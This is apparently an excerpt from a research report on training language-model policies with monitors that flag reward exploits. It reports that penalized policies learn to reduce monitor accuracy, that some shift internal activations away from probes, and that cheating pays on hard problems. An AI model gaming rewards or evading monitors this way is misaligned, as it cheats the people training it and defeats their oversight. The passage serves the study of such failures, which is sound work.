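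Penalizing responses that a monitor flags makes the monitor's output part of the reward, so the policy can learn to make the monitor less accurate. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed exploits better but increased this risk. In the most extreme setting, 40 percent of runs degenerated into wrong answers. When the monitor is a probe, they recommend discarding flagged responses instead. This kept the policy from shifting its internal activations away from what the probe detects, although some runs still learned the exploit. When the monitor was a language-model judge, discarding didn't help, but using a more capable judge did. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 percent of test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had been about equally accurate before training.

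If the training loop also updates a reward model, a response discarded from the policy's update could still serve as a negative example for training that model. This would lower the score of similar exploits that the monitor misses. Neither study had a reward model to update, so this remains untested.

Problem difficulty also affected whether the policy learned to cheat. Under the flipped-label monitor, an exploit earns an average reward of 0.8. If the monitor also flags 10 percent of honest attempts, an honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 0.2 + 3p on average, so cheating earns more on any problem the policy solves less than 20 percent of the time. When Wong and colleagues replaced some hard problems with easier ones, the initial success rate rose from 20 to 49 percent, and the share of unmonitored runs in which the policy learned the exploit fell from 100 to 60 percent.
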